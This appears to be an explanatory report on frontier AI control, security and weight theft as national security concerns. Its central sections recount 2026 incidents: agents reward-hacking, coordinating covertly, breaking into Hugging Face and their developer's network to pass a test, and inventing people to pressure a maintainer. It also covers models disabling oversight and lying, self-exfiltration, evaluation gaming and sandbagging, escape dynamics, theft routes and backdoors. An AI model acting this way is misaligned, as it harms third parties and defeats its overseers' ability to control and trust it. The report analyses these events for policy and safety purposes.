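# Control, security and loss of control over advanced AI as national security concerns

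## What does it mean to control, secure or be first to build advanced AI?

The control and security of advanced artificial intelligence are national security concerns about who directs and who possesses the most capable AI models. Control is the ability to steer a system, including adjusting or stopping it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Security is the system's resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose advisers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments care about control and security partly because they also want to lead in AI, and a state gains much less from its lead if it cannot direct its model or if a rival has copied it.

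### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, produce software and answer scientific questions, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as playing chess. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, which makes it harder to write rules about frontier models. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave this problem to a group of federal agencies. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret test to decide which models qualify.

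A developer that owns a model mostly owns a very long list of numbers, called weights. Data passes through layers of connected nodes, and each weight sets how strongly one node affects another. Software, rather than engineers, sets the weights during training by measuring the model's errors on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Because the model's behaviour comes from training and nobody writes it down in advance, developers cannot fully predict it, which makes the model hard to control.

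An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can create files, take actions on the web and delegate work to other agents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) notes that agents might therefore replace human actors as well as assist them. Because an agent can act without waiting for a person to decide, its mistakes may do damage before anyone checks. The amount of damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent with access to a cloud computing service, for example, has options that a customer service chatbot lacks.

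A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. Sometimes developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. In other cases, the model learns the wrong goal in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. The coin case is more worrying for a security official because the agent's behaviour in training would have looked faultless.

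Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance on all or almost all of them. People therefore disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers think it has already arrived.

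Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Recent US government usage has made the term ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Under that definition, a program that forecasts electricity demand is Super Intelligence. Several agencies use both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence", sometimes on the same web page, so readers of recent US documents have to work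 out each time which meaning applies.

One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both an AI that rewrites itself and one that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the loosest usage would cover almost any technology in history. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. They wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic,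 which makes the Claude models, had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Fortune (2026) reported that the same essay puts Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges at more than 80%.

Whether such a cycle would run away depends on the returns to research. As a toy model, suppose that capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*p*, and that two rivals follow the same curve six months apart.

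- If *p* = 1, growth is exponential, and the leader's capability stays a fixed multiple of the follower's.
- If *p* is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and the multiple grows without limit as that date approaches.
- If *p* lies between 0 and 1, perhaps because good ideas become harder to find, percentage growth slows and the follower's relative disadvantage shrinks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, though no real system becomes infinitely capable. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Many strategic arguments about six-month leads rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that *p* is greater than 1. AI researchers are still divided over whether an explosion is possible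 at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Theft, misbehaviour and handover

If a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights of a model that excels at finding software flaws, it gains a model that works as well as the original. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. Theft here also includes taking the methods needed to reproduce a model. A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights through distillation, training another model on its outputs.

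Another kind of failure is a model acting against its developer's intentions. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which models were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The serious version is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and regaining control is hard or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the abilities needed for this, but their evidence stops at December 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and broke into other systems.

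People can also give control away. For example, a military command might let AI sort intelligence reports in a crisis because they arrive faster than officers can read them, and later let it rank the possible responses too. After some years, the staff might be unable to do the work unaided or tell whether a ranking is sound, so the command could no longer take the decisions back. This can happen without any theft, even if the model does exactly what its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against such a "handover" of society to AI in a November 2026 statement that appears in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He worried that AI could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor.

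Poor security can cause both theft, which is a failure of security, and a failure of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Lax rules about who and what may move files out of a network make it easier for an intruder to steal the weights and for a model to escape, meaning to act or copy itself outside the computers where its developer meant to keep it. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. An intruder may also tamper with a model instead of stealing it, by inserting hidden code during development that later gives someone unauthorised control while the developer continues to run the model. Theft also makes loss of control more likely, because the thief acquires any misalignment along with the weights and becomes one more party that could mishandle the model.

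Security is only a partial remedy. RAND's five security levels rank developers' defences by the strongest attacker they should stop. A developer could reach the highest level even if its model were badly misaligned. Better security also does not help an institution that has lost the ability to make its own decisions.

### Three meanings of "first"

Winning the AI race can mean at least three different achievements, though American politicians and executives tend to speak of it as if it were only one. Trump, for example, said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins.

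A country's developers may be the first to train a model with a given ability. In the United States, those developers are private companies, and the armed forces gain nothing from this until they have the model, the computers to run it and people who know how to use it.

Being first to field a model in the armed forces is different from being first to build one, and arguably matters more. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, told a US Senate subcommittee that states that adopt a military technology well have historically tended to gain an advantage over those that make the breakthrough. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, bases this on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 study of how military innovations spread. If the pattern holds for AI, a country could train the best model and still not be first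 to use it militarily, either because its military buys slowly or because a rival steals the model and uses it sooner.

The most a state could gain by building advanced AI first is a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome its rivals' defences, including nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe the ways this is usually expected to happen, including AI that could locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to get round those countermeasures. Other writers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

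None of these achievements guarantees the next. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the military could absorb AGI and whether AGI would overcome anyone's deterrent.

### RAND's five hard problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, published a paper on what AGI would mean for American security. Mitre set out its five problems for the Senate subcommittee a month later:

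1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", for example a cyber capability that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation in one strike.
2. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it widely, by changing whether hiding beats finding, precision beats mass, or central command beats dispersed command.
3. It might serve as a "malicious mentor" that takes non-experts through the steps of developing a dangerous weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but sees the practical barriers falling.
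4. It might become an actor in its own right, outside human control, and in the extreme resist attempts to turn it off.
5. The pursuit of AGI might bring instability whatever the technology can really do, because a state that believes its rival is close may strike first or arm in haste.

Loss of control is the fourth entry on RAND's 2025 list. Theft has no entry of its own, though it would aggravate several of the others, since a stolen model could give a rival a wonder weapon or a criminal group a malicious mentor. The list also omits the gradual handover of decisions to AI. A later RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to addressing it. The paper names two conditions for benefiting from AI at all, which are that humans retain meaningful agency and that there is enough stability among rivals to make that possible.

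In an interview RAND published in May 2025, Mitre said a sensible strategy should "not over-optimize for any one" of the problems on the list. Mitre said a Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the only concern is having the lead, but it might spur China to race and so add to global instability. A moratorium until developers can be certain of control would address the problem of rogue AI, but it risks letting China or another country pull ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

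The advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how much weight to give each of the five entries. Some experts think that loss of control could end in human extinction, and others find that scenario implausible. Both groups could accept all five and still spend a defence budget very differently.

### From AI research to security policy

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good all worried, in the early days of computing, about machines beyond human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected this worry to the strategic question of whether the first project to build superintelligence could dominate the world. Few people in government had reason to consider that question at the time. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago hardly anyone expected AGI within their lifetime. Scholars of international relations began to write about AI,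 but Rendall and colleagues say that this work was overwhelmingly about narrow systems.

That changed within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and Mitre cites this testimony for the idea of loss of control. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England, and their joint declaration listed control and cybersecurity among the risks at the frontier of AI. RAND began its programme on the geopolitics of AGI the following month. Bengio later wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum.

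In the May 2025 interview, Mitre said that technologists were "a little out of their depth" on national security and that many security specialists had not kept up with where the technology might be going. By September 2025, scholars of war and deterrence had joined the discussion. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence and Sarah Kreps's essay on how faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

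## How could a developer lose control of its own model?

A developer could lose control of a model through a series of small failures that begins in training and ends with copies that nobody can switch off. The early failures happened at several organisations in 2026. There is no known case of copies that nobody could switch off, so any account of that final stage rests on argument.

### How a model learns to break rules

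Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model may earn a high score in an unintended way, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then strengthens that behaviour too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes an example in its technical report on an incident in July 2026. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Training reinforced the copying because the copy earned a reward.

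Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and that an honest attempt passes with probability *p*. Cheating passes with probability *q* if it goes undetected, but the scorer detects it with probability *d* and then imposes a penalty *c*. Training favours cheating whenever (1 − *d*)*q* − *dc* is greater than *p*. On an impossible task *p* is zero, so training favours cheating unless the scorer detects it often or penalises it heavily. A heavier penalty deters only cheating that the scorer can detect, so it may push a model towards cheating that the scorer cannot detect.

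Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training also misbehaves elsewhere, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade press report. The company trained a model in 80 of its real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward function. The same model without the extra training did nothing comparable. This comparison makes the experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the year's incidents, although bad environments made up a much larger share of the training than they ordinarily do. Still, when Anthropic reviewed the environments it was actually using in April 2026, it found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of them.

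A model with this habit can do little harm until it has tools. Agents need to run programs and install software, and some tasks also require web access. Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with few outside connections. The agent still needs some connections to do its work, and it tends to probe them when it gets stuck. If it finds that breaking a rule helps with the task, its training may favour doing so.

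A large developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once, so software does most of the monitoring and people mainly see alerts. Supervision catches a problem only if someone recognises that an odd alert matters and stops work that colleagues want finished.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent a target program and one specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared a server from which they installed software. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence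 and teamwork. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared server as a message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

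Each agent had its own task, but the agents divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruited agents that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the other agents useful information. METR thinks the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

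The evidence of the agents' motive comes from the reasoning text they produced as they worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They did not simply submit them, because they expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its answer. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score rather than freedom from OpenAI. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

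Impossible tasks explain much of this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), according to OpenAI, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. They do not seem to have joined the attack out of ignorance of the rules. METR found reasoning in which agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and then joined because it would help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack took part in it.

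OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. They had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the shared server as a message board and a route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator rights over it. The company replaced it with a clean server and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board by the next day.

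Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access on 13 July, and it announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own, and only because agents had by then attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July, some of them took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and spread to connected systems in the company's research network. In a separate run that day, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code from an earlier break-in by other agents, which had remained on the shared server after those agents' runs were ended. The new agents used these to regain administrator access and then took over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, where their changes may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

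METR's investigation did not cover 19 July, so the account of that day comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Incidents at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident within days. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.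 AISI discovered the incident three days after the behaviour began and contained it within an hour.

In the British case, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no agent escaped, but it had not expected them to use that access on people. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of persistence at a hard task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In at least one case, a real website had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the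 records of what agents did. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, but the January one went unnoticed for about seven months, which raises doubts about supervision.

Evidence about Google and Meta comes mostly from a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an online summary of METR's findings, reports 44 documented incidents of misalignment and says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the incidents were spread across all the major AI companies. If so, something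 peculiar to one company's training cannot explain them all.

### What would make the loss permanent

OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the programs that ran them. This works as long as every copy of a model runs on computers that the developer controls. A lasting loss of control would therefore probably begin with a copy on computers outside the developer's control. The July agents did not need such a copy, because it would not have raised their scores. An agent with a longer-term goal might well need one, since almost any goal is harder for an agent to achieve once it has been switched off.

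An escaped copy would need a lot of expensive chips to run. It would have to rent them, steal access to them, or find a person or government willing to supply them. The July agents stole access on a small scale when they took over a cloud sandbox rented by another company's customer and used it as a base for the attack. Running a frontier model on stolen machines for months without the owner noticing the bill would be far harder.

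The copy would also have to survive attempts to remove it. Suppose that each running copy obtains enough computing power to start *g* new copies a month, while defenders find and delete a fraction *r* of all copies. The number of copies then changes by a factor of 1 + *g* − *r* each month, so the copies spread if *g* is larger than *r* and die out if it is smaller. A model could raise *g* by earning or stealing money. It could lower *r* by hiding, keeping spare copies or persuading people to leave it alone, which the invented people in the British case were a crude attempt to do. This calculation ignores the fact that defenders and the software they are chasing both learn, but it shows why a single escaped copy need not be a catastrophe and why a delay in noticing it matters.

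The agents of early 2026 did not meet this standard. METR's assessment of the four companies covered rogue deployments, in which agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. That judgement covers agents from before mid-March, several months older than those that attacked Hugging Face.

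### When models build their successors

A misaligned model that works on its successor has less need to escape, because its developer already gives it access to training code, computing power and test results. If it writes flawed scoring software, whether deliberately or because its own training rewarded cutting corners, the next model learns from flawed scores. Weaknesses could then build up from one model to the next while the people in charge understand less and less of the work.

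The July incident included a mild version of this. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using an unauthorised message board, and its later review found that training reinforced such communication. The more serious kind of communication, in which agents shared material they should not have had, rose sharply over one training run, although nobody intended to teach the model to do this.

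Oversight already depends on AI as well. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that took a while to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of its write-ups did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. A developer that uses its models to check the safety of the next generation has the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

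Faster AI development makes all of this harder to correct. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR thought that much of the gain came from AI itself. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and METR warned that the gain might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also pointed to METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

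Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November, and an early warning that outsiders can confirm only four months later is of limited use if progress has doubled in speed.

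### Loss of control or careless testing?

Many of the facts fit the unalarming explanation that people ran dangerous tests badly. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and overlooked the alert of 27 June. AISI left internet access open, and errors in some of its instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. Country News presented the British case as evidence of lax safeguards around testing. OpenAI calls the July events an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of circumstances.

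OpenAI also has experimental evidence for its position. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests that the model's behavior depends heavily on its circumstances. It does not show that the ordinary product is safe at every scale, because a high rate can still produce many attacks after falling a hundredfold. If 700 out of 30,000 agents would join an attack, a hundredfold fall would leave seven, although those seven might never find one another.

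Carelessness does not explain all of the evidence. In several of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise legitimately but misbehaved anyway, so AISI says that the faulty instructions do not fully account for what happened. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company later retreated from the letter. By the end of August, its own analysis, as reported by ITmedia, pointed to two faults in the models. They tended to explain away evidence that the supposed simulation was real, and they pursued goals recklessly.

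How the agents understood their situation remains uncertain. AISI could not establish when its agent's reasoning treated the people it contacted as real, and Anthropic's models had been told that everything was simulated. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional poses a different problem from one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway. The OpenAI case is harder to excuse as a mistake of this kind, because the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

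The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether they were. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and AISI has no product to sell.

The July incident was a serious failure of control, but not a full loss of control. For about eleven days, from the new message board to the alert of 19 July, the agents acted outside anyone's effective direction. As sceptics point out, people could have switched the agents off at any time, and OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing. It did not act sooner because nobody there knew that there was an attack to stop.

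Careless testing and loss of control are also related, because if a developer ever loses control of a model, carelessness will probably be part of the reason. Attributing an incident to careless testing is reassuring only if developers become more careful as their models become more capable. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models' abilities grew. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, notes that Robinson's worries are mostly mundane and that he is not especially concerned about human extinction.

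### How likely is a lasting loss?

Anthropic has raised its published estimate of the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, but the company raised it to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. It did so partly because of behaviour in controlled tests. In one test, several agents competed for resources in the same workspace, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

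Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with several claims. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining misalignment. If all of these claims hold, the risk is low for several reasons; it may still be low if only one holds, but that conclusion would then depend entirely on that claim.

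METR's review suggests that Anthropic is closer to the second position. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that training had aligned them or that safeguards would stop them. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so,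 the disagreement about the reasons matters more here than the agreement on the rating, because limited capability is the one reason that becomes weaker with every new model.

It is also hard to measure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models recognised in some tests that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or because a poor result would lead to less monitoring. Good behaviour and low scores in such tests are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

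The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also based its reassuring judgement on models' limited abilities. Bengio and colleagues added that models were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Experts still disagree about how likely a lasting loss of control is.

Sceptics can point out that every incident so far ended when people intervened, and that none of the agents is known to have sought power for its own sake. A frontier model also depends on large, conspicuous data centres whose owners can cut the electricity. Those who worry more reply that an agent can do harm without seeking power for its own sake. The agents in July broke into another company and then into their own developer's network just to pass a test. The need for a data centre is a real obstacle to an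 escaped copy, but it offers little protection against a model already running inside one with its developer's permission, doing research the developer has come to depend on.

Both camps could accept the same account of what happened in 2026, but they disagree about whether supervision will improve as fast as the models do. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's experiment suggests that ordinary safeguards can greatly reduce misbehaviour, but the company also restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers.

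## How could a model be stolen, and how well are the leading ones protected?

A developer can supervise its model well and still lose it to a thief who reaches the computers that hold the model or the people who work on it. An outsider could copy the weights, learn the training methods, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or secretly alter it. Each attack calls for different defences, and the security ratings reported in the news mostly concern the weights.

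### What a thief could take

The weights are the most attractive target because they hold the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, argues for guarding them. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but RAND considers neither much of an obstacle. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

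What a thief can do with a stolen model still depends on how many chips they have. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte, so a single copy needs at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could probably rent ten chips and use the model to search for software flaws. A government that wanted tens of thousands of copies working as agents would need whole data centres, so a stolen model is most valuable to a state that already has them.

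A thief can also run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to customers, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. However, the stolen copy does not improve when the developer trains a better model, so a thief who wants to keep up must steal again or learn to train such models.

That makes the training methods worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power as the leader for the same result. Stolen methods can therefore make up for a shortage of chips. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because they exist in code, documents, messages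 and people's memories, and a valuable idea may be short enough to leak in a conversation at a conference.

An attacker who alters a model might, for example, make it write subtly flawed software whenever a certain phrase appears. RAND acknowledges this danger, but its security levels do not cover it, so a developer could have a good rating and remain exposed. A developer that keeps a digital fingerprint of the finished weights can detect later changes to them. The fingerprint does not help if the attacker tampered with the training data, because the model was already compromised when the developer took it. Testing may not reveal the problem either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly worries that the Chinese models many American businesses now use may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

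### Ways in

A RAND report lists 38 ways attackers could get a model's weights, grouped into nine categories, and attackers have already used the great majority of them. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

The most familiar route is network intrusion. An attacker exploits a software flaw or tricks an employee into giving up a password, and then works towards more sensitive systems. Sometimes the attacker can find an easier target, such as a less protected copy of the weights that someone made for convenience. The experts largely agreed on how feasible these attacks are.

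Insiders already have some of the access that an outside attacker would have to gain. A foreign intelligence service might bribe or threaten an employee, or help its own candidate get a job at the company. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Attackers can get around an AI developer's own defences by going through its suppliers. Developers rely on software written by others and on equipment and services from many outside firms. A malicious change to any of these can arrive in an ordinary update or delivery. A supplier may also hold confidential information about the developer's systems.

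Physical attacks range from a visitor plugging in a small device to an armed break-in or, at the extreme, a military takeover. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a target device.

Finally, working computers give off signals, such as radio emissions, that can reveal something about the data inside them. An attacker might use these signals even against machines with no network connection. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible this is, as they did about the other methods that only a few states use.

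There is little public evidence about the most capable attackers. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of known thefts is therefore not reassuring, and outsiders have to take claims about what states can do partly on trust.

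A state can also try more than once. If, for illustration, each operation against a developer had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With a hundred attempts, it would be about 87%.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A frontier model takes much longer to copy than a password list, which gives its defenders an advantage. The illustrative model above, with a trillion parameters at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits long. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

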